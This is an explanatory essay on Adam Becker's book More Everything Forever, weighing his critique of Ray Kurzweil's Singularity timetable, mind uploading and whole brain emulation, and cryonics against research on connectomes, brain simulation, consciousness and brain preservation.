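# Adam Becker's critique of technological immortality: mind uploading, cryonics and life extension

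## Becker's book and the timetable for ending death

*More Everything Forever* is a 2025 book by the science journalist Adam Becker about the futures that technology leaders hope to build, including one without death. Many of its subjects belong to or borrow from transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Becker has a PhD in astrophysics from the University of Michigan, according to his author page at Scientific American, and hosts a podcast, *Dreaming Against the Machine*. He has lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for almost fifteen years. In early 2026 he told another podcast, *Computer Says Maybe*, that he wrote the book partly because he was frustrated by reporters' credulity about beliefs he kept encountering in the Bay Area.

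Becker argues that superintelligent machines, cities on Mars and endless life form a single vision, that science gives little support to any part of it, and that it flatters the people who hold it. Earlier critics had mostly warned that such futures would be bad, and Becker adds that they would not work. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he agreed that the book's project is to stop billionaires from setting the terms for how everyone else discusses the future. Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes his political conclusion that the existence of billionaires is "the fundamental problem at the core of this book".

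Becker uses the phrase "ideology of technological salvation" for the shared belief that technology can solve every human problem and let people transcend all limits, including death. He chose the word "salvation" after checking its meaning with a Christian friend. He told *Computer Says Maybe* that because the body dies, people who want to escape death are drawn to the idea that a person is really a pattern, software that could run on other hardware. Believers sometimes answer that a resemblance to religion does not make them wrong. Becker agrees, but says they are wrong for separate, scientific reasons.

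### The Extropians and Ray Kurzweil

In the book's second chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Becker traces the modern movement to the Extropians, a circle of Californian futurists. Max More and Tom Morrow, who had both changed their surnames, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They coined the word as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. In the first issue, they promised articles on artificial intelligence, life extension, cryonics and space colonization, as well as libertarian politics and "intelligent use of psychochemicals". In 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute, whose email list was an early place for many people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to discuss transhumanist ideas. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

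People in this circle hope to escape death in three ways. Mind uploading would transfer or copy a person's mind into a computer. Cryonics stores the bodies or heads of the legally dead at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. Life extension would slow or reverse ageing in people who are still alive. The political scientist Dave Karpf, in his *Book Review* of Becker, describes the Extropians as expecting to conquer death soon through a mix of mind uploading and cryonics.

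Ray Kurzweil set dates for these hopes. He is an inventor with dozens of patents, in fields from text recognition to music synthesizers, and he joined Google as a director of engineering in 2012. He also hopes to re-create his dead father from boxes of papers and other traces. He expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human being can do, and medicine will start giving diligent people back a year of life for every year that passes. By 2045 he expects the Singularity, his name for the moment when people merge with machine intelligence and progress becomes too fast to follow. Mind uploading, cryonics and life extension all depend on these dates. Kurzweil is in his seventies, so on his schedule he needs to survive only a few more years. If he dies too soon, he would leave instructions for machines to scan his frozen corpse after the Singularity.

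Kurzweil's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2009 he predicted that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, but it could not. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates are much lower. Becker thinks Kurzweil is mistaken but not a fraud, and told Benjamin Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!* that he "is not lying".

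### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially and will continue to. He argues that this happens because tools help people make better tools. Pottery furnaces made smelting possible, which made metalworking possible, and today engineers use computers to design the next computers. His evidence is a chart of milestones that get closer together towards the present. The car came five thousand years after the horse-drawn cart, and the Moon landing came less than a century after the car. He extends the chart back through evolution to the first cells, and says that fifteen independent lists of milestones show the same pattern.

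Becker explains exponential growth with money. Someone who earns a dollar a day has $11 after eleven days and $31 after thirty-one. Someone who starts with one dollar and doubles it daily has $1,024 on the eleventh day and more than a billion dollars on the thirty-first. On the third day the two have similar amounts, $3 and $4. Becker agrees with Kurzweil that this early similarity is why people often miss exponential growth at first, and he recalls doubting a correct forecast of COVID-19 cases in early 2020.

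S-shaped, or logistic, growth starts like exponential growth and then flattens as it nears a limit. Kurzweil's own example is a pond in which lily pads cover 1 per cent of the water and keep doubling. Pure doubling gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent, and the next doubling would exceed 100 per cent. If instead the ratio of covered to open water doubles each time, the cover runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91 per cent, with ever smaller gains after that. The first three or four figures are too similar to show which curve the pond is following.

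A second argument for the Singularity comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, and does not depend on the chart. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It would design a superior successor, which would do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1962 he had guessed that a computer able to design better computers would probably exist by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. Kurzweil combines this feedback loop with his historical trend, but either could fail without the other failing.

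### Becker's objections

Becker first objects that the milestone chart reflects what people remember. He borrows a game from the critic Chuck Klosterman in which players name one real person from each century, working backwards. Most manage the recent centuries easily and stall before 1400. Plenty happened in the seventh century, but players know less about it. A list of great inventions has the same bias. If its compiler recalls roughly as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before them, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present whatever the true pace of invention. Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the germ theory of disease, the periodic table and the railway, and its biological half mostly follows the line that leads to humans. Using fifteen lists doesn't help much, since their compilers were all looking back from about the same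 moment.

This disposes of the chart as proof of a general law, but some technologies really did grow exponentially. Becker turns next to the best known example, Moore's law, the observation by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014 the number rose by a factor of about two million. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, found that sustaining the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Becker reports from the same paper that research productivity across the American economy is more than forty times lower than in the 1930s, and that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing steadily. He concludes that Moore's law is a case of diminishing returns.

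He is right about the returns to each researcher. But the doubling went on for over forty years because, as Bloom and colleagues had written in their 2017 working paper, growing research effort offset the falling productivity. Their result shows that exponential progress requires more and more research effort, but not when it will stop. Physical limits may make that date easier to estimate. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, and nobody can build a transistor from less than one atom. The engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu, a member of Intel's board, told Becker that the cost per transistor has already started to rise, although manufacturers can still pack more and more transistors together.

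Becker's third case is speed. For thousands of years no one could reliably travel faster than a horse, at about 35 miles per hour. Steam trains matched that by 1830, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets raised the record until 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 miles per hour. When Becker finished the book in 2024, nobody had gone faster. Even the Parker Solar Probe, the fastest object humans have made, owes its speed to falling towards the Sun. Becker picked this example because it suits his argument, much as he says Kurzweil picked milestones. It shows that a technological exponential can run for more than a century and then stop for decades, though it cannot show that computing will stall.

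Becker's most striking example is a 1960 forecast by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, who fitted a curve to some two thousand years of population estimates. The curve was hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. The population doubles each time the years remaining before a fixed date are halved, and it becomes infinite on that date, which never happens with exponential growth. The date was Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth peaked at 2.2 per cent a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023.

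The authors were joking, at least about the day. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026) adds in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to curb the numbers first. Becker says the same, and the joke serves his purpose because the curve fit two millennia of data well and still bent within a few years of publication.

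But Becker's principle that every exponential ends is weaker than he makes it sound, because Kurzweil only needs exponential growth to last until 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one approach nears its limit, another takes over, and the successive S-curves add up to one long exponential. Computing went from electromechanical machines to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, then to integrated circuits, and each continued the growth as its predecessor's slowed. On this view, another technology will take over when silicon reaches its limit.

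Becker answers in *Machines of Loving Grace* that this is cherry-picking again, since the series leaves out the abacus, the ancient Greek Antikythera mechanism and Charles Babbage's analytical engine, none of which fits the trend. A more serious objection is that nothing guarantees the next technology will arrive on time. In 2005 Kurzweil named three-dimensional circuits of carbon nanotubes as the successor to silicon and expected them about now, but they have not arrived. Quantum computers promise large gains on a few specialised tasks but are not a general replacement for silicon. The speed record is the better rebuttal, because it too was a stack of S-curves, from horse to train to car to aeroplane to rocket, and no sixth curve followed. Kurzweil has shown that S-curves can stack, but his dates require them to keep stacking, at the right moments, for another two decades.

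### What AI has done since

Becker also made forecasts. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long stretch of stalled progress after a boom, might come soon. Becker writes that human-level intelligence is "a long, long way off" if it needs something with the power of a human brain, connected to a body and a world. He told Hendrix in April 2025 that it would not arrive within four years in any meaningful sense. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, also doubted that current methods would soon lead to self-improving general AI, and said that most members of the main American AI association shared this doubt.

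The AI winter did not come. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result and its machine-checked proof that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. The publication *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers. AI agents have also begun to do AI research. In November OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that, of the tasks its agents were given that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an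 estimated 46 per cent without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

These results overturn Brooks's warning and damage the argument behind "a long, long way off". Becker argued that no foreseeable computer could match the brain, because its synapses are analogue, chemicals alter how they work, and cells other than neurons matter too. But the systems that produced these proofs do not simulate a brain. On *Computer Says Maybe*, Becker had already conceded that developers might reach human abilities by another route and that he could not "mathematically" prove otherwise. He still found it hard to believe that anything so much simpler than a brain and body could do the same things, an intuition that now carries much less weight.

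The economic argument is weaker too. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, growth is the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity, and Becker assumed that the number could not keep rising exponentially. Software that does research can raise it without anyone training another scientist, which is an early and partial form of Good's feedback loop. Becker's counterargument is a 2022 study that found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as weather prediction and chess. Linear gains were evidently enough to reach famous open problems, but the need for exponentially more computing power may also keep the loop from accelerating indefinitely.

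None of this confirms the 2029 date. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of those tasks, and at three quarters of the ones that involved writing code to serve models to users. Becker is also right that nobody has agreed on a definition of human-level AI, which will make the forecast hard to score. He has not softened his criticism. *Dreaming Against The Machine* ran an episode in September 2026 on AI as a financial bubble, and another in October, *The AI Doom Sex Cult* (2026), on why listeners should not take warnings of AI catastrophe seriously. He could be right about the bubble, since investors can overpay for a technology that works.

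Becker's case against the rest of the timetable is stronger, because better algorithms do not by themselves produce a brain scanner or a cure for ageing. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the resolution of noninvasive brain scans was doubling about every twelve months, but Becker found that it was not appreciably better in 2024 than in 2000. A computer can check a proof soon after another computer writes it, but researchers have to build a scanner and test it on living tissue, and they have to give a drug against ageing to people and wait years to see whether they age more slowly. AI may well shorten the search for both, but the mathematical results of 2026 are no guide to how much it would shorten the building and the waiting.

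## Copying a mind into a computer

People use the term "mind uploading" for three proposals. One is to reconstruct a person from the records they left behind. Another, whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain in detail and run a simulation that behaves as the brain did. The third is to add machine parts to a living brain until they do most of its thinking. Kurzweil hopes for all three, but their requirements are very different, and Becker's objections apply to some more than others.

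### A person from records

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker describes how Kurzweil plans to bring back his father, a conductor who died in 1970. A computer would read fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, while microscopic robots would collect DNA from the grave and memories of him from Kurzweil's own brain. So far Kurzweil has a chatbot he calls "Dad Bot", a language model given his father's writings. In 2024 Kurzweil said that it answers each question with the best reply his father actually wrote. When he typed a question about the meaning of life, it replied "Love". Becker thinks such answers look like generic ChatGPT output.

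*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case, a language model trained on someone's diary, to distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. The diary model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

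Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, while a device that recorded a person's whole life would store fewer than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most about two bits per synapse, and someone would still have to work out which neurons connect to which. Kurzweil has much less data. If each of his boxes held 2,500 pages of dense text, together they would hold about 3 × 10^9 bits, tens of thousands of times less than the lifetime recording. The DNA would add little, since identical twins share DNA but not memories.

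Kurzweil accepts that one can argue the machine would not be his father, but says it could be more like his father than the man himself would be if he were still alive. That could be true only if the machine is judged by how well it matches other people's memories of his father.

### Scanning the living and the dead

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. They divide emulation into scanning the brain, turning the images into a software model, and running the model. Most of the workshop's experts thought the scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Becker objects that no scanner can show single synapses in a living brain, or even groups of hundreds of them.

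He is right, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) faces physical limits as well as slow progress. Sandberg and Bostrom found that MRI was the only non-invasive method that could work even in principle. But water molecules drift in living tissue, which blurs any detail finer than about 7.7 micrometres. That resolution is more than a thousand times too coarse for uploading. The brain also moves with every heartbeat, by 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres in cats.

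Their own method avoids this by scanning dead brains, which means the person has to be dead before the copying starts. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software traces the neurons from one slice to the next. So Becker's objection counts more against Kurzweil, who wants nanobots to read living brains, than against whole brain emulation in general. The physicist Richard Jones, reviewing Becker's book in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, thinks calling the nanobots "unproven" is an understatement.

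Merging gradually with machines seems to avoid that drawback. In the most complete version, a device would replace the brain piece by piece, and each artificial piece would exchange the same signals with its neighbours as the living tissue had. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to be harder than scanning, because the device would have to read a living, changing brain and connect to it at the same time. Anyone who could build such a device could more easily take a dead brain apart and scan it. Kurzweil also imagines a looser merger through brain-computer interfaces. In 2024 he blamed safety worries for their slow progress, and suggested that computers might soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop the interfaces without testing them on people. Becker points out that building such a simulation would already require the brain scanner.

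### How much detail is enough

Becker's most important practical objection is that nobody knows how much of a brain a copy has to include. Besides synapses, whose strengths vary continuously, he lists neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond), glia (the brain's other cells) and the protein machinery inside each neuron. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, told Becker that neurons and synapses are not "just generic widgets", and that the information needed probably exceeds all the computing power society will produce for many decades.

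The point about analogue synapses is the weakest of these. Engineers routinely simulate continuous processes such as airflow on digital computers by calculating in small enough steps. Brains are also noisy, so an error smaller than the noise should make no practical difference. The other points are serious, and Sandberg and Bostrom had listed much the same ones in 2008. They cited a count of 272 signalling substances with known receptors, and thought a model would probably have to include every way such chemicals modulate neurons.

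Sandberg and Bostrom hope that the brain has what physicists call scale separation, where large-scale behaviour does not depend on the fine detail. A programmer can emulate an old computer by copying what happens to its bits, without simulating the electric currents in its chips. Turbulent water lacks this separation, so a simulation that leaves out the small eddies soon gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if the brain resembles turbulent water in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

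In a 2014 essay, *Your Mind will not be Uploaded*, Jones argued that engineers deliberately gave computers a clean digital layer, but evolution had no reason to give brains one. He considers the molecule, not the neuron, the basic unit of information processing in living things. This is a good reason for doubt but not a conclusive one, because even in systems nobody designed, large-scale behavior can sometimes be predicted without the small-scale details. For example, physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules.

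The amount of computation a simulation needs depends almost entirely on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it for a human brain by multiplying the number of things to track by the operations each needs per time step and the number of time steps per second. The last column below converts their figures into running time on a machine that does 10^18 operations a second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputers when Becker was writing.

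| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Time to run one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 1 second |
| Also electrical states within each neuron | 10^22 | Nearly 3 hours |
| Also neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 10^25 | About 4 months |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | About 3 years |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | About 3 × 10^17 years |

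Kurzweil estimates that matching what the brain does would take 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, and that simulating it at a tenth of real speed would take up to 10^19. Becker replies that the 2008 roadmap suggests the brain's power "could easily be" ten million times greater than this upper bound, or 10^26. The roadmap does include that figure, but as the computing power needed to track proteins and gene activity. The workshop's consensus covered only the first three rows of the roadmap's table, so Becker picked a figure just beyond it. The first row is below Kurzweil's upper bound, but it may contain an error, because 10^15 connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps a second multiply to 10^19.

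Becker also puts personal computers at about 10^12 operations a second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lowest estimate. Becker's figure is too low for any machine with a good graphics card. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming card released in January 2025, does about 10^14, and its 2022 predecessor came close. Matching a person's abilities may take even less computing power than Kurzweil's lower figures. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes an estimate, based on comparing AI with the brain at narrow tasks, that 10^15 exceeds the brain's basic capacity. But an AI can match a person's abilities without being a copy of anyone, so the larger figures in the table apply to uploading.

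Processing speed is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take only about 10^14 operations a second. It would also take one to two terabytes of memory, while the largest single data-centre chip they consider holds 288 gigabytes. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Becker's objection about missing biological knowledge is therefore stronger than his objection about computing power.

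### Worms, flies and mice

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons, is the natural test case for copying a mind into a computer. John White and colleagues published its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them, in 1986. They spent fifteen years on the work, recording about 5,000 chemical synapses and piecing together sections from five worms.

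Forty years later nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a collaborative project launched in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but in the version its members described in 2018 signals ran only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added signals from the body back to the neurons. It simulates 136 neurons, fewer than half of the worm's total, and they drive a body with 96 muscles. The model reproduces one realistic behaviour, zigzagging towards an attractive chemical. Zhao's team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the properties of the others from similar cells. They then tuned the connections until the network's activity resembled that of live worms.

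Research on the worm also supports Becker's point about neuromodulators. In 2023 Randi and colleagues measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating one neuron with light and watching the other. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

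Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging for uploading. In 2024 researchers published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, which has nearly 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. They treated every neuron as the same simple spiking unit and left out neuromodulators and glia, but still correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. At least for short reflexes, a model can leave out much of what Becker lists.

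But flies share the same reflexes. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, which last for days, and an upload would have to preserve these differences. Sandberg and Bostrom propose that someone who knew a particular animal should be able to recognise it in its emulation. A model built from one fly's connectome that reproduced that fly's turning preference would be much better evidence for uploading than any number of correct reflexes.

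Mammal brains are much further from being fully mapped. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of its brain. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software detected the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The project had also recorded the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse watched videos, and few wiring maps come with such recordings. The largest human sample mapped is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

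Researchers can simulate much more of a brain than they have mapped. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) announced a model of mouse cortex, running on a supercomputer, for "virtual experiments". Since nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, modellers at this scale have to use rules to fill in most of the wiring. Such a model may be very useful for studying disease, but it doesn't contain the memories of any particular mouse.

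Brain maps are getting cheaper. The cost fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, and could approach $1 by 2030. Even at that price, a human connectome would cost close to $100 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing. Better AI has since brought the cost of correction down to roughly that of imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. AI progress helps most directly with this part of the problem.

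It helps less with finding out what the neurons do. No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from mammals to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Anyone who emulates a human brain will therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which researchers cannot yet do reliably in any animal. Researchers may learn from larval zebrafish whether this is possible. One team has recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish and is mapping the same fish's brain.

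### Whether a simulated mind would be a mind

Becker also rejects the computational view of the mind, the idea that a person is a pattern that could run on other hardware. Kurzweil, who holds a blunt version of this view, has called a person "a software program" with no backup. Becker quotes Rodney Brooks, who points out that people have compared the brain to hydraulic machinery, then a telephone exchange, then a computer. Brooks expects the latest comparison to fail like the others. The zoologist Matthew Cobb adds that brains evolved, so there is little reason to expect them to work like machines people design.

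These are good reasons to distrust talk of files and backups, but they do not show that simulating a brain is impossible. Meteorologists simulate storms, which are not computers either. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument depends on the brain's parts following rules that a computer can calculate, not on the brain being organised like a computer.

A similar argument comes from embodied cognition, the study of how thinking depends on the body and its surroundings. Hendricks says that a simulation would have to include the whole body and a world for it to live in. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree, and their plan includes both. They estimate about 10^14 operations a second for the muscles and several times that for a convincing environment, a tiny fraction of what the brain would need. The spinal cord has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, but it learns too, and a copy given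 a generic one might spend months relearning how to move. Embodiment makes an upload harder to build without ruling it out, and a crude body might well damage the mind attached to it.

Becker also charges that uploading assumes dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things. Max More, the co-founder of the Extropians, answered this charge in a 2013 essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, writing that a mind always needs some physical medium but that the medium need not be biological. This is a form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. More's answer works against the charge as stated, since Descartes believed that a mind could exist without a body, while a program can't run without hardware. But More assumes that the material doesn't matter, which critics of uploading deny.

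The philosopher David Chalmers has an argument for that assumption, which he applied to uploading in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. Suppose that surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that send exactly the same signals, so your behaviour never changes. If your consciousness disappears along the way, it must either vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron took you from full consciousness to none, which is hard to believe. If it faded, at some stage you would have only dim experiences but sincerely insist that they were vivid, while reasoning as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely survive the replacement.

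The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the best recent case against this in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, but nobody can cleanly separate what brain cells do from what they are. Neurons constantly rebuild themselves, and the brain's basic job is to keep a body alive. Consciousness may depend on these living processes. If it does, simulating a brain would not produce experience, just as simulating a storm does not produce rain. Seth also doubts that silicon could perfectly replicate a neuron. For example, some neurons may fire partly to manage their own metabolism, and a part with no metabolism could not fully replace them.

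Chalmers's argument assumes a perfect replacement, which may have to be alive, so Seth has found a real gap. His storm comparison is less persuasive. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a simulated calculator gives real answers, and the dispute is over which of these a mind resembles. Seth presents the dependence on life as a serious possibility, not as something he has proved. Experiments may not decide the question either. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a copy could pass every test of behaviour without any strong assumption about the nature of mind, and that only the claim that the copy has experiences requires one.

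### The original, and the failures

Becker sets aside the question of whether a copy would be you, though it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive this way. If a scan left the original alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the original would still expect to die. Destroying the brain during the scan would leave only the copy, but that does not obviously make the copy a continuation of the original. Gradual replacement of the brain appeals to many people because a second person never appears.

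Hendricks raises a different concern, that the first nearly working emulations might suffer. A slight mismatch between signals from the eyes and ears is enough to make a person seasick, and these emulations would have many such faults at once. He fears that developers would create thousands or millions of conscious beings that were "probably suffering horribly" and then switch them off. If Seth is right, the simulations would feel nothing, but uploading would not save anyone either. The danger is greatest if the functionalists are right, which is also the only case in which uploading is worth attempting as an escape from death.

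## Cryonics and the machines that would reverse it

Whole brain emulation would start with a well-preserved dead brain. People who choose cryonics also want their brains preserved, and they hope that cold will keep them intact until someone can repair them or run them as a simulation. Companies already sell cryonic storage, although nobody can yet repair a stored brain.

### From legal death to liquid nitrogen

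A cryonics team cannot legally begin until a doctor has declared the patient dead, so it tries to be at the bedside when that happens. *Human Cryopreservation Procedures* (de Wolf and Platt, 2020) has chapters on the first steps, which are keeping blood and air moving, cooling the body and giving medications. The team then replaces the blood with cryoprotectants, chemicals that act as antifreeze. If enough of them reach the tissue, it vitrifies as it cools, turning glassy without forming ice that would crush the cells. Finally, the team lowers the body, or just the head, into liquid nitrogen at −196 °C.

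Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, explain that every drop of 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, a century in liquid nitrogen would do about as much chemical damage as five minutes at body temperature. Background radiation would take about 6,000 years to add up to a lethal dose, according to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in *Will Cryonics Work?* But extreme cold can crack organs, because different tissues shrink at different rates. In September 2026 the European provider Tomorrow.bio announced a system that stores whole bodies at about −140 °C to avoid such cracking, as the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) reported.

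Few people have gone through the procedure. Alcor, an Arizona organisation that dates from 1972, had just over 200 patients in 2024 and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan had about 200, according to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024). Preserving a whole body costs about $200,000, according to Alastair Philip Wiper's *For $200,000 you can have your body cryogenically preserved after death*. In 2016, Wait But Why's *Why Cryonics Makes Sense* gave lower prices of $80,000 for a brain alone at Alcor, and $28,000 to $35,000 at the Cryonics Institute.

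A few thousand living people have signed up for cryonics. Slashdot's *Cryonics Company Charges a Monthly Subscription Fee* (January 2023) quotes a Bloomberg columnist who wrote that one Berlin provider's customers were mostly men in their late thirties who tended to work in technology. Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, has also signed up. He calls this an ideological statement and does not necessarily expect cryonics to work.

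### When a person is gone

Becker's case against cryonics relies on Michael Hendricks, the neurobiologist who also criticised uploading. In a passage collected in *More Everything Forever Quotes*, Hendricks calls current commercial practice "garbage" and says companies are making "puddles of pink mush in a liquid nitrogen tank". He allows that doctors might one day chill living people to near freezing and keep them in a kind of hibernation, but he objects to starting with the dead. By the time the cryonics team arrives with its saws, he says, the tissue is already breaking down fast.

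In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient and stop the blood flow, and the brain's electrical activity temporarily ceases. Patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely intact. *Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites this, and the recovery of avalanche victims whose hearts had stopped in the cold, as evidence that long-term memory depends on the brain's structure rather than on continuous activity.

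Supporters of cryonics base their reply to Hendricks on that point. Merkle argues that a person dies not when the heart stops but only when the brain is so damaged that no technology, however advanced, could work out what its structure had been. He calls this information-theoretic death. Someone patient enough could piece together a shredded letter, but nobody could recover one from stirred ashes. Merkle adds that if doctors eventually revive a patient, the patient was never dead.

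That last step is true by definition, and it doesn't show whether the patients now in storage are more like shredded letters or ashes. That depends on what survives dying, the chemicals and the cold.

### Brains preserved in the laboratory

In 2010 the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation to find out whether anyone could preserve a brain well enough. He had seen the cryonics community's microscope images, which showed single frames of badly dehydrated tissue. Nobody could tell from these whether the tissue was traceable, meaning a researcher could follow each synapse back to the neurons it connected. His foundation offered $100,000 for a large mammal's brain that was traceable and would probably last at least a century.

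Aurelia Song won with a method called aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which IBTimes UK describes in *Cryogenically frozen rabbit brain returned 'near-perfectly' from preservation*. Song's team pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, through the blood vessels of rabbits and pigs. This held the tissue in place, so that adding antifreeze over several hours didn't crush it. The team then cooled the brains to −135 °C, rewarmed them and looked for damage.

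Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (2026) describes how the foundation checked the result. Hayworth watched Song preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres, fine enough to trace synapses about 100 nanometres wide. He and a second neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, followed neurons through the images and agreed that she had won. When the foundation announced the rabbit prize, it said the result answered a main scientific criticism of cryonics.

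It did so only for brains that receive the fixative before or at the moment of death. A brain preserved this way also can't simply be warmed up and restarted, because glutaraldehyde bonds the proteins together and kills every cell. The method leaves a very detailed record of the brain's structure.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether that record contains memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 of them. Respondents estimated the probability that a brain successfully preserved by Song's method would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but few answers were close to it, and most clustered around 10 or 75 per cent. About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and their strengths, but they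 did not agree on how much fine detail would be needed to read those memories.

Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists contacted replied to the survey, and its second author, Emil Kendziorra, runs a cryonics company. The specialists were less optimistic, with a median estimate of 30 per cent against 50 for the rest, although that gap could be due to chance. Despite the survey's weaknesses, the result makes it hard to dismiss the idea as a fringe belief. But it gives little support to Kurzweil's timetable, since the median respondent gave the first human brain emulation an even chance of arriving only by about 2125.

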